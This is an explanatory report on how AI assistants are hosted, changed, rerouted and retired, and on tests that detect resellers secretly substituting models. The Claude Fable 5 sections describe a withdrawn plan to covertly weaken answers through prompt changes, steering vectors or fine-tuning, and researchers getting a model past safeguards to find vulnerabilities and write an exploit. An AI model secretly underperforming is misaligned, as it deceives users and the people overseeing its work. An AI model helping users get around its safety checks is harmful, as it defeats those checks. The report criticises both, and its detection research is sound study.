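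Bodea and colleagues assume that an attacker controls all of the cloud company's ordinary software, but that the protected hardware works correctly. They don't defend against physical attacks, or against side channels, which reveal secrets through signs such as timing. The first exclusion is serious because the cloud company has physical access to the machines. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack in which a device costing under $1,000, attached to a server's memory, extracted the keys that sign attestation reports. With such a key, a dishonest host could forge the evidence in step 4. The protection would still make the data much harder for remote hackers and most of the cloud company's staff to reach.

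Confidential computing also slows some work down. When Bodea and colleagues gave each agent its own protected virtual machine, each machine took about 18 seconds to start, and storage handled 28% fewer small reads per second than on an ordinary one. In a simulation with 10,000 agents and a million prompts, the slowest 1% of tasks waited at least 38 seconds to start, more than 20 times as long as with ordinary isolation. Omega avoids much of this slowdown by running many agents in one protected machine and isolating them from each other. Its designers report that it matched the speed of unprotected systems in their own tests, which used one type of AMD processor with NVIDIA H100 graphics processors.

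For the payment fix, Omega would hide the refund code from the cloud company and could limit which tools the agent calls. It can't protect what the agent sends elsewhere, so the payment company still sees the test refund and GitHub still receives the new code. The cloud company can still see when she works and roughly how much data she sends.

Attestation identifies software but doesn't show that it is harmless. A program that copied every prompt to a log would also produce a valid fingerprint. Somebody has to inspect the program that matches the fingerprint, and most users can't do that.

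#### Apple's Private Cloud Compute in 2026

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, launched in 2024, handles requests from Apple Intelligence, the AI features on Apple devices, when they need a larger model than the device can run. Apple promises that the servers use a request only to answer it, that its staff have no special access while the system runs, and that an attacker can't single out one user's requests. Apple publishes the software so that researchers can examine it, and they can also test live servers through its bug bounty programme, according to Neowin's *Apple is expanding Private Cloud Compute beyond its own data centers*.

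Until 2026, Private Cloud Compute ran only on Apple's own chips in its own data centres. In June, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that new Apple Intelligence features would also run on Google Cloud, using NVIDIA's graphics processors. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* reports that the core security model stayed the same. But users now rely on more companies. Google runs some of the machines, and Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), who work for Google, credit Intel and NVIDIA as partners in building the platform.

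The expansion began as a preview, and the full protections were due to arrive gradually over the summer. Apple kept its own servers running alongside it. In July, InfoQ (2026) reported that an updated security guide would follow later in the year, and that Apple and Google hadn't disclosed which Google regions were involved. A user who relied on the 2024 design could therefore be sending requests to a newer system before outsiders had its full documentation.

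Apple built the system for its own features, so it wouldn't run the developer's coding agent. OpenAI's Private Inference comes closer because it would hide business customers' prompts and answers from OpenAI even while the model processes them. In late November 2026, OpenAI was testing it with a small group of companies and had given no date for a wider launch, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026).

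A provider that can't read prompts still wants to detect abuse, so the monitoring has to run inside the protected area or on the customer's side. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that encryption and attestation can support strong safety checks as well as privacy. Users then have to trust the monitoring software too, since it reads everything and sends a signal out. The attested fingerprint can cover that software, but again this helps only if somebody inspects the software.

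### A model on the user's own machine

If the developer runs an open-weight model on her laptop, the prompt never leaves it. No provider can log the refund code, scan it for abuse, train on it or receive a court order to preserve it. She can check this by disconnecting from the internet and asking the model a question, so she doesn't have to trust a retention policy or check a signed report.

The rest of the assistant may still use the network. The app can send analytics, a plugin can upload commands, and the agent can search the web with terms that describe the problem. VS Code's background tasks use Copilot's built-in models by default, even if she picks a local model for the chat. If her test contacts the payment company's server, that company still sees the refund. She would have to turn off each of these connections or block them with a firewall.

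If the provider keeps no copy, the main place the data could leak from is the history the harness stores on the user's disk. Encrypting the disk protects that history if someone steals the laptop, but doesn't stop a malicious plugin from reading it while the user is logged in.

She also has to accept a weaker model or buy expensive hardware. A model that fits on her machine may be enough to fix a failing refund test in a small shop. If that model fails, she can send a stronger remote model only the function that calculates refunds and an invented example of the error, without the customer data or the rest of the shop's code. She then has to choose the context herself, but the provider receives only a few dozen lines.

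## How the model behind an assistant gets changed

An open-weight model on the developer's own laptop stays the same until she replaces it. In every other arrangement, somebody else can change how her assistant behaves without changing the name on her screen. If the assistant fixes the payment test on the first attempt but fails to fix a similar test a week later, the cause may be chance, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. It may also be any of six changes.

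| Change | What happens | Who can cause it |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | A product name starts to refer to a newer model | The provider, or the vendor if it owns the name |
| Routing | Software chooses a model for each request | The vendor, the provider or a company gateway |
| Safety fallback | The provider blocks a request and another model answers it | The provider, and the vendor if it has to set up the fallback |
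| New instructions or settings | The same model gets a different system prompt, effort level or history | The operator or the vendor |
| Retirement | A model stops answering, and another may take its place | The provider, the cloud company or the vendor |
| Government order | The provider has to withdraw a model | A government |

### New weights and automatic routing

Providers offer models as fixed versions called snapshots, which often have a date in their names, and under aliases, which providers can point at newer versions. They can also change the default model in a chat app. On 5 May 2026 OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default to GPT-5.5 Instant, which it described as more accurate and more personal, with fewer gratuitous emoji, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). Paying users could keep the previous default, GPT-5.3 Instant, for three months. The default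 for free users has since changed again, to GPT-5.6 Luna, according to OpenAI.

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT as a group of models, some fast and cheap and others slower and better at reasoning, with a router that chose one for each question. Sam Altman wanted it to replace a menu of models that he called a "very confusing mess". Goldman (2025) reports in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that many users had assumed GPT-5 was a single model and resented losing control over which one answered. Others missed older models that they had treated as friends or therapists, and developers complained of worse performance. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o for paying users, fixed faults in the router and raised usage limits.

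Routing can serve the user well by sending simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, to a weaker model that answers faster. But on a flat-price plan, the provider pays for the extra computing when it picks the stronger model, so it has a financial reason to pick the weaker one. The user can't easily tell whether a poor answer came from a hard question or a weaker model.

In September 2025 OpenAI also began to route messages by topic. A more cautious model answered sensitive or emotional messages, even if a paying user had selected GPT-4o. One subscriber called the model menu "basically UI theater". Nick Turley, an OpenAI executive, said the switch was temporary and applied to single messages. Users couldn't turn it off, and ChatGPT didn't make it clear when it happened, according to Nield in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*.

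OpenAI had a good reason not to let users turn off rerouting, since a person in distress might be the first to do so. But this doesn't justify giving users unclear notice. Labeling each rerouted answer would have addressed much of the complaint and kept the protection.

OpenAI stopped automatically switching users of its free and Go plans to reasoning models on 11 December 2025. GPT-5.2 Instant became their default, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. It was the fastest and cheapest model in its series, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. The change made the assistant more predictable for these users, but their hard questions no longer went to a stronger model automatically.

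### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

An assistant can get worse while its model stays the same. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. These changes also affected the Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but not the API.

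On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default effort level from high to medium. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the app appeared to have frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much less waiting. A message in the app explained the change, and Anthropic later made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on the default. After users said they would rather have better answers and choose lower effort for simple tasks, Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April.

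The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic wanted to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to make the session quicker and cheaper to resume. Instead, the program kept clearing it on every later turn. If the developer had left the payment fix for more than an hour, the agent would have carried on with little record of why it had changed the rounding. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. Anthropic believes the bug also used up their allowances faster, because its servers could no longer reuse earlier calculations.

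The bug got through human and automated code review and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce, so Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. It released a fix on 10 April.

The third change was an instruction in the system prompt. On 16 April, when it launched Opus 4.7, Anthropic told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls, and no more than 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. When the complaints continued, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic deleted the instruction on 20 April.

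The 3% comes from one test, and Anthropic gives no comparable figure for the other two changes, so nobody outside the company can say how much worse the assistant became. According to Anthropic, the decline was hard to identify because each change reached a different group of users on a different date, which looked from outside like a broad, inconsistent loss of quality. At first the company couldn't tell the complaints from the usual variation in feedback.

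The faults were in the harness, so a developer who called the same models from her own program would have noticed nothing. She would presumably have had the same trouble as everyone else if she had used her own API key inside Claude Code. Anthropic promised to test every system prompt change on each model, introduce risky changes gradually, and have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code. It also reset all subscribers' usage limits.

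### Claude Fable 5 and its hidden limits

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use, but has additional safeguards called classifiers. These are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous subjects. At launch they covered cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model through distillation. When a classifier blocked a request in one of Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice.

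This can change the results considerably on some kinds of work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the models, gives scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks in a command-line environment. Mythos 5 scored 88%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. In 20.9% of Fable's attempts, a classifier triggered a switch to Opus for the rest of the task. The safeguards therefore removed more than two-thirds of the new model's lead over Opus. On SWE-bench Pro, where the problems are more like the payment fix, the safeguards made almost no difference: Mythos scored 80.3% and Fable 80%.

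The original system card also described a fourth safeguard, which worked differently. It applied to requests for help with developing the most advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective, and the limits would "not be visible to the user". Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the passage, which named three methods:

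- **Prompt modification:** changing the text that the model receives
- **Steering vectors:** adding numbers to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction
- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning:** attaching a small set of extra weights trained for the purpose

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The estimated effect was therefore small overall but concentrated. If every organisation sent the same number of requests, at least 30% of the requests from those affected would have received a weakened answer. The true share was probably lower, since organisations that build AI models tend to be heavy users.

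Anthropic already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models. It argued that a technical limit would stop the people most willing to break that rule. Its wider concern was that Claude might help other developers build dangerous systems faster, without adequate safeguards. Keeping the limits secret would also have made them harder to evade, because a developer who doesn't know that an answer has been weakened has no reason to rephrase the question.

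The passage was deep in a 319-page document, but researchers found it within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, objected to losing access to the best tools "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own AI research while weakening it for others. Goldman (2026) collected these reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* and noted that safety experts who usually side with Anthropic also criticized the policy.

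The worst feature of a hidden limit is that users can't distinguish it from an ordinary mistake. A researcher whose request the classifier had wrongly flagged might have spent days looking for a fault in her own work, and she couldn't have complained about the error because she would never have learned of it. Users the classifier never flagged could also have wondered whether a bad answer was deliberate. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's assurance in the original card that Claude would "still respond helpfully". That assurance was hard to reconcile with a measure designed to make Claude less useful.

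Anthropic changed the policy on 10 June, the day after the launch. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Goldman. From that week, flagged requests about AI development would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged requests on the other subjects did. The company warned that it might block more innocent requests while it refined the classifiers. It corrected the system card on 11 June. The restriction remained, though Willison had hoped, in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, that Anthropic would drop it.

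### Who finds out about a fallback

The current rules for Fable 5 and its successor 5.1 cover the same four subjects. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Opus 5 now answers blocked questions on biology and chemistry, and Opus 4.8 answers those on cyberattacks. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and notes from earlier sessions. The developer's conversation could therefore switch from Fable 5 to Opus halfway through the payment fix if the agent opened an old report about a security hole in the checkout page. Opus would stay selected for the rest of the conversation unless she switched back, and if she did, the same report might trigger the classifier again.

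How much she would learn depends on the app.

| Where she uses Fable 5 | What happens to a blocked request | What she sees | Whether she can prevent the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's apps, including Claude Code | Opus answers it | A notice, and a label on the answer | Yes, with a setting that pauses the conversation instead |
| Another company's app, through the API | The API refuses it, unless the developer of the app has set up a fallback | Whatever the app shows her | Only if the app lets her |
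| Cursor, according to a staff reply in 2026 | Opus answers it | Nothing in the editor, but Opus appears in her usage and billing records | The reply mentions no setting |

When a model on Anthropic's API refuses a request, the app receives a normal response with an empty answer and a stated reason, such as "cyber". A program that checks only for error messages could mistake this for a finished job. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the app's developer can name up to three substitute models to try instead, or leave the choice to Anthropic, whose recommendations may change. After a substitute takes over, the API can send later requests in that conversation straight to it for about an hour. Those later responses carry no marker of the switch, so the app has to check the model name, which is included in every response.

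In *Is there any indication within Cursor when Fable 5 falls back*, a user asked how to tell whether Opus had taken over from Fable 5. A Cursor staff member called the switch "an Anthropic decision, not Cursor's" and passed on a request for an indicator. Anthropic decides which requests to block, but the API doesn't fall back to another model by default, so Cursor must have turned this on unless it had a special arrangement. Cursor would also have received the name of the answering model and could have displayed it.

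Visible blocks show attackers which wording to avoid. Anthropic now charges for some requests that it refuses before the model has written anything, to make it expensive to test its safeguards in bulk. The charge covers biology, distillation and AI development, where Anthropic measures few mistaken refusals. Customers whose legitimate requests are refused by mistake in these areas also pay.

### The order of 12 June 2026

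Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately and used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology to other countries. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality as they used the models, so it switched off both for everyone.

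The government feared that hostile users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the concern. It came from a report by Amazon researchers who had made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result, repeated the work with other models and found that weaker ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process with clear and fair rules.

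The order affected people who had no dealings with Anthropic. Vercel, which runs a gateway to many companies' models, suspended Fable 5 for all its customers and couldn't tell them when the model would return, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*. Requests that had worked minutes earlier returned an error. Fable's users had no warning, whereas Cursor's users had 76 days to prepare for OpenAI's planned cutoff.

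The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the case as the first known use of export controls against a particular advanced AI model. The firm advises companies to find every tool that might call a restricted model through an alias, a router or a fallback rule. A company that had set its software to adopt the newest model automatically could have moved to Fable 5 on Tuesday and lost it on Friday. The firm also recommends checking that contracts and data rules permit a replacement model before moving work to it.

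On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day and was due to return to the large cloud platforms later.

Fable 5 returned under the same name but with a new classifier, which Anthropic had worked on with the government. It blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A developer who had used Fable 5 on the payment test in the model's first three days might therefore have got Opus for the same job in July.

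Anthropic also had to change what its models said about these events, which happened after their training ended, and did so with a passage in the system prompt. The passage, which Willison (2026) published in August, gives Claude the dates of the suspension and tells it to confirm them if asked.

### Retirement and replacement

Providers retire most models on a schedule because running old models takes computing capacity they want for new ones. They announce a date after which requests to the old model fail.

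| Company and type of model | Minimum notice | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, publicly released | 60 days | Opus 4.5: announced 23 November 2026, ends 22 January 2027 |
| OpenAI, generally available | 6 months | GPT-5: announced 11 June 2026, ends 11 December 2026 |
| OpenAI, specialised versions and image models | 3 months | GPT Image 2: announced 10 November 2026, ends 10 February 2027 |
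| OpenAI, previews | As little as 2 weeks | GPT-5.5 Cyber Preview: announced 5 November 2026, ends 1 February 2027 |

These periods apply to the API. OpenAI allows itself to move faster for reasons of safety or compliance, and it appears to have broken its six-month rule on 14 October 2026, when it gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 without stating a reason. Users of the ChatGPT app had less time. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later, though users had fought to keep it the previous summer.

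A customer who reaches the model through another company may have a different deadline. Amazon sets its own retirement dates, and so does Google for the Claude models it operates itself, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. The cloud company DigitalOcean gives 14 days' notice. Databricks, which sells access to several companies' models, sometimes gets short notice from a provider. It then temporarily sends requests for the old model to a similar version if the price is the same and existing software will still work, so the customer's app keeps running with a different model.

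Subscribers to Kagi, a paid search engine, have reported less careful replacements. Kagi lets them build custom assistants, each with its own instructions and choice of model. One subscriber had set an assistant to use Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. After Kagi dropped that model, the assistant used Claude 4, which is much more expensive. Its settings also listed Claude 4, so the subscriber could no longer prove what the old setting had been. They noticed the change only because they regularly checked the cost below each answer.

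Another subscriber's assistants used GPT-5.1 and Mistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral. Kagi replaced those models with newer ones from the same two companies, but the assistants switched to Kagi's own Ki Quick, which the subscriber suspected was running on Claude. If so, the prompts had moved to a provider that may keep flagged content for up to two years. Someone who picks a model for its provider's privacy terms loses that protection when the vendor switches them to another provider's model. The subscriber suggested that Kagi choose the closest model from the same provider or the most private one available, or show an error until the user selects a new model. Only the error guarantees that no prompt goes to a company the user hasn't chosen.

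### What a snapshot keeps fixed

A developer who builds her own assistant can pin its model by requesting a particular snapshot instead of an alias. The provider then shouldn't replace the weights while that snapshot remains available, and she can test a new version before adopting it. Pinning doesn't keep the model available for longer. In the forum thread *Clarification needed*, a developer asked whether the alias for GPT-5 mini would keep working after its dated snapshot ended, and OpenAI's list shows both ending on 11 December 2026. An alias for Opus 4.5 will also stop working on the same day as its snapshot.

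Even the recommended replacement can change during the notice period. The forum thread lists GPT-5.5 as the successor to GPT-5, but OpenAI's list now recommends GPT-6.1 Sol, so someone who prepared early would have tested a model that OpenAI no longer recommends.

Several other things can change around a pinned model:

- **The harness and its system prompt:** The three faults in Claude Code would have affected a user who had selected one exact model.
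- **Safety classifiers:** Anthropic updated its biology classifier for Fable 5 on 6 August 2026 in its own apps and API. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were to follow, so for a time the same model could block different requests on different clouds.
- **Available settings:** Since October 2026, the newest version of Anthropic's API has rejected the temperature setting, which developers used to make answers more or less random.
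- **The machines and software that run the model:** A provider can change these without changing the weights, and small differences may affect the output.

*Claude Opus 4.8がnerfされた可能性の検証v2*, an article on the Japanese developer site Zenn, examines the common suspicion that a provider has secretly changed a model. Its author felt that Opus 4.8 was noticeably worse at times from mid-June 2026, especially in Claude Code, and then recovered. The article finds too little evidence that Anthropic secretly swapped the weights. It points instead to the serving machines, the system prompt, effort settings, fallback and the program version. One person's impression can't show which of these was responsible, or whether anything changed at all, and detecting an undisclosed swap requires repeated tests.

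To keep more of this fixed, the developer could call a snapshot from her own harness, with her own system prompt and an explicit effort level. The provider would still control the classifiers and decide when to retire the snapshot.

### Quick fixes and stable behaviour

Providers sometimes need to change a model's safeguards immediately. If Anthropic had announced its new cybersecurity classifier 60 days in advance, anyone who knew the technique from the Amazon report could have kept using that technique for another 60 days. Similarly, few users would want a notice period before a provider fixes a bug that makes an agent forget its reasoning.

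Users need stability because they build on what they have tested. The developer may have spent weeks adjusting her project instructions to one model, and a new model may follow them differently. A bank may have to approve each model before its staff can use it. Researchers who compare results over several years lose their baseline when a provider retires a model, a drawback that Anthropic acknowledges. The company has promised to preserve the weights of its old models and hopes to make the models available again someday.

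These needs conflict less than providers' behaviour suggests, because few of the changes that angered users were urgent. Nobody would have come to harm if Anthropic had tested its limit on answer length for another month, or if OpenAI had kept GPT-4o in the menu when it introduced the router. When a change isn't urgent, a provider can keep offering the old version for a while, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3 Instant. A provider can announce even urgent changes as it makes them. Anthropic took two days to replace its hidden limits with visible ones, so it had chosen to hide them without any technical need to.

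The developer still has to decide what should happen when the chosen model can't answer. In a chat, most people would probably prefer an answer from Opus to none. The risk is greater if she leaves an agent working on the refund code overnight, because a weaker model may do the job badly, or the app may send the code to a company whose terms she never accepted. For unattended work, she should turn off automatic switching where the app allows it. If a classifier then blocks a request, she will find the task unfinished in the morning, along with the reason.

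## Testing which model answered

Most of the changes described so far left a trace, such as a notice, a retirement date or a model name in the billing records. But the service that answers a request also supplies the model name on the answer and the bill. A gateway can charge the developer for an expensive model, send some of her requests to a cheaper one, and put the expensive model's name on all of them. Researchers call this model substitution. Unlike disclosed routing or fallback, it leaves her only the text of the answers as evidence.

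### What a tester has to find out

Suppose a service advertises a model M. It answers a share ρ (the Greek letter rho) of its requests with another model, M′, and uses M for the rest. A tester sends N prompts and sees only the text that comes back. If P(y | x) is the probability that M answers prompt x with text y, and P′(y | x) is the same probability for M′, the service's answers follow the mixture

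Q(y | x) = (1 − ρ) · P(y | x) + ρ · P′(y | x)

An honest service has ρ = 0. The tester has to decide from N answers whether ρ is greater than zero.

A service that swaps a tenth of its answers (ρ = 0.10) saves less money than one that swaps them all, but it is harder to catch. Over 200 requests it swaps about 20 answers, and if it picks them at random, the chance that it swaps none is less than one in a billion. The tester almost certainly has swapped answers, but has to recognise them among about 180 genuine ones. A single swapped answer rarely looks wrong. For example, a cheaper model asked to correct the rounding in the refund code may well write the same line as the genuine model.

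Asking an assistant which model it is isn't a reliable test. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) put such questions to several open-weight models 500 times each. The answers gave only the model's family and developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind, so they couldn't rule out a smaller model from the same family. When the researchers asked about size or numerical precision, fewer than 5% of the answers were right. A service can also dictate the answer through the system prompt. When the prompt began "You are LLaMA", the answers from other companies' models usually gave the name Llama. Or the service can recognise the question and send it to the model it advertises.

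A tester could instead compare the service's answers with those of a trusted copy of M. However, honest services don't all run a model in the same way. They may set a different level of randomness (the temperature) or add their own default system prompt. Some penalize repeated words. Many store the weights at lower precision, for example in 8 bits instead of 16, which saves memory but slightly changes the calculations. Cai and colleagues tried to remove these differences by turning randomness off, but across 100 prompts, the text from several services never exactly matched the text from the researchers' own copies of the same models. A fair tester therefore has to check whether any honest way of running M could have produced the answers.

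### Earlier tests and trusted hardware

Cai and colleagues also tried the statistical tests available in early 2025. In most of these experiments, the substitute was a copy of M with its weights stored at lower precision.

- **Text classifier:** This is a program trained on labelled answers to recognise which model wrote a text. Earlier research had found that it could tell different models apart about 98% of the time. On compressed copies it was right about half the time, no better than tossing a coin.
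- **Model equality testing:** The tester collects one pile of answers from the service and another from a trusted copy, and measures how much the piles differ. The tester then shuffles the answers between the piles many times to see how large a difference chance alone produces. For a larger model, this caught full substitution. When the service swapped only 20% of answers, it raised an alarm about 5% of the time, the same rate that the test allows for an honest service.
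- **Benchmarks:** Llama 3 70B solved 88.4% of a set of school maths problems at full precision and 87.5% when compressed, a smaller gap than the variation between runs. A service can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and answer them with the real model.
- **Log-probabilities:** Some services return the probability of each token along with the text. These numbers reveal small changes in the weights, so Cai and colleagues consider them the strongest evidence that software can provide. But a service can simply stop sending them, and the tester needs M's weights for comparison.

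The researchers concluded that no software test then available was reliable against a determined cheat, and recommended trusted hardware with attestation. In their test, a protected server was about 15% slower than an unprotected one when handling a single request. With 64 requests at once, it produced 943 tokens a second, compared with 971 without protection, so the speed is acceptable for a busy service. The larger obstacle is that the service has to install the hardware and publish enough about its software for outsiders to check the signed evidence, which a service that swaps models has no reason to do.

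### How API-TAIL recognises swapped answers

A change in temperature or system prompt affects all of a service's answers, while partial substitution affects only some. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer test that uses this difference. It corrects for what a batch of answers has in common, then counts the answers that still look unusual. The tester needs M's weights, so the method works only for open-weight models.

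The tester sends ordinary prompts to the service and runs each answer through a local copy of M. At every position, the copy calculates the probability of each possible next token, and the tester looks up the probability of the token the service returned. The surprisal s of that token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability. It is 0.11 for a probability of 90% and 2.30 for a probability of 10%.

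At a given temperature T, the tester can also calculate the average surprisal H that M's own choices would have at that position, and their variance σ². For a whole answer, the tester adds these up over its tokens:

S(T) = Σ (s(T) − H(T))

V(T) = Σ σ²(T)

z(T) = S(T) / √V(T)

S measures how much more surprising the answer is than text M would write. Dividing by √V puts short and long answers on the same scale. Answers that M wrote at temperature T score around 0 and rarely above 3.

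In a simplified 30-token answer, M at temperature 1 gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10% at each position. M's own answers then contain three unlikely tokens on average. For an answer with k unlikely tokens, the formula reduces to z = (k − 3) / 1.64, so five unlikely tokens give a score of 1.2 and eight give just above 3.

Now suppose an honest service runs M at a temperature of about 1.37, and its answers contain five unlikely tokens on average. If the tester assumed a temperature of 1, about 23 of 200 honest answers would score above 3, more than the 20 answers that a service with ρ = 0.10 would have swapped. To avoid this mistake, the tester tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one at which the batch's scores add up closest to zero, which here is about 1.37. At this temperature, an answer needs 12 unlikely tokens to score above 3, and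 on average fewer than one honest answer in 200 has that many. A swapped answer with 15 unlikely tokens still scores 4.9.

The swapped answers raise the fitted temperature slightly. In one set of tests, swapping 10% of the answers raised it from 0.498 to 0.567, which was not enough to hide all the swapped answers.

Finally, the tester counts the answers that score above 3 and compares the count with a threshold. To set the threshold, the tester generates answers with M under 16 to 19 honest configurations, including different temperatures, penalties, a default system prompt and compressed weights. For each configuration, the tester simulates 2,000 honest tests and finds the count that 95% of them don't exceed. The threshold is the highest of these counts.

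In one of the researchers' settings the threshold was 7, so the test raised an alarm if at least eight of the 200 answers scored above 3. If the service had swapped 20 answers, about eight of those would have to score above 3 to trigger the alarm. A substitute model whose answers score above 3 only a quarter of the time would produce about five such answers, and the test would usually miss it.

### Detection rates and false alarms

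An endpoint is one service's offering of a particular model. Mei and colleagues tested 26 honest endpoints for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Google's Gemma 4 31B. To measure detection rates, they mixed real answers from substitute models with answers they had generated using the claimed model. The detection rates in the table are for mixes in which 10% of the answers came from substitute models, and the false-alarm rates are for 200 requests.

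| Claimed model and answer length | Substitute | Detected with 200 requests | Detected with 400 requests | Highest false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, up to 30 tokens | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside company | 33% | 62% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, up to 400 tokens | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside company | 69% | 93% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, up to 400 tokens | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
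| Gemma 4 31B, up to 30 tokens | Gemma 4 26B | 89% | 100% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B, up to 400 tokens | Gemma 4 26B | 100% | 100% | 6.9% |

A test of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. It detected every 10% swap to DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, which comes from a different family than either claimed model. Model equality testing and another earlier method, calibrated on the same honest configurations, detected none of the 10% swaps in the short-answer settings where the researchers tried them.

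The test never caught a 10% swap to Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model, when the answers were long and came from the developer's own platform. It caught the same release from an outside company 69% of the time. How a service runs the substitute can therefore matter as much as which model it uses. A dishonest service would do best to swap in an older version of the same model and adjust its settings, and many users wouldn't notice that swap.

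The results also depend on which configurations the tester accepts as honest. When the researchers left out repetition and presence penalties, the test wrongly flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of trials with short answers. Including the penalties cut the rate to 3.5%. One service that openly adds its own system prompt triggered an alarm in 79% of tests with short answers and 99% with long ones. Cai and colleagues count undisclosed compression as substitution, while Mei and colleagues include compressed weights among the honest configurations. A customer who pays for full precision and gets a compressed copy may therefore get no warning from API-TAIL.

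### Resellers of closed models

Outsiders don't have the weights of Claude or GPT models, so they can't calculate these scores. But they can buy answers from the model's maker and compare them with a reseller's.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) ran such tests on unauthorised resellers like those that Claude Code's hidden marker was meant to catch. The researchers found 17 of these services in the code of 187 academic papers. They directly tested eight models on each of three services, 24 endpoints in all. Their main tool, LLMmap, sends a fixed set of questions and matches the answers to those of known models.

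Eleven of the 24 endpoints (46%) failed the identity check, and three more matched the right model but with unusually large deviations. One service charged the official price for GPT-5, but its answers resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Two services sold DeepSeek's reasoning model, but their answers resembled those of the company's non-reasoning model. In a controlled experiment with known models, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of swaps.

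These error rates make it unlikely that all 11 failures were mistakes, but the test may have misidentified the substitutes. The endpoints sold as GPT-5 that resembled GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on competition maths, which is surprisingly close for such a small model. In two other mismatches, the test identified a more expensive model than the one advertised (GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o mini, and GPT-5 instead of GPT-5 mini), a swap that would save a reseller no money.

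Zhang and colleagues caution that a mismatch doesn't show intent. A reseller may have bought access from someone else and not know what it is selling. A fingerprint match supports a claim about which model answered but can't prove it, and differences in quality or speed can have other causes. The researchers don't extend their findings to the 14 services they didn't test.

A service can pass the identity check and still give much worse answers. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the official model, but they answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.8% for Google's own service. The researchers suspect that the resellers had switched off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. An endpoint's price didn't predict how much accuracy it lost.

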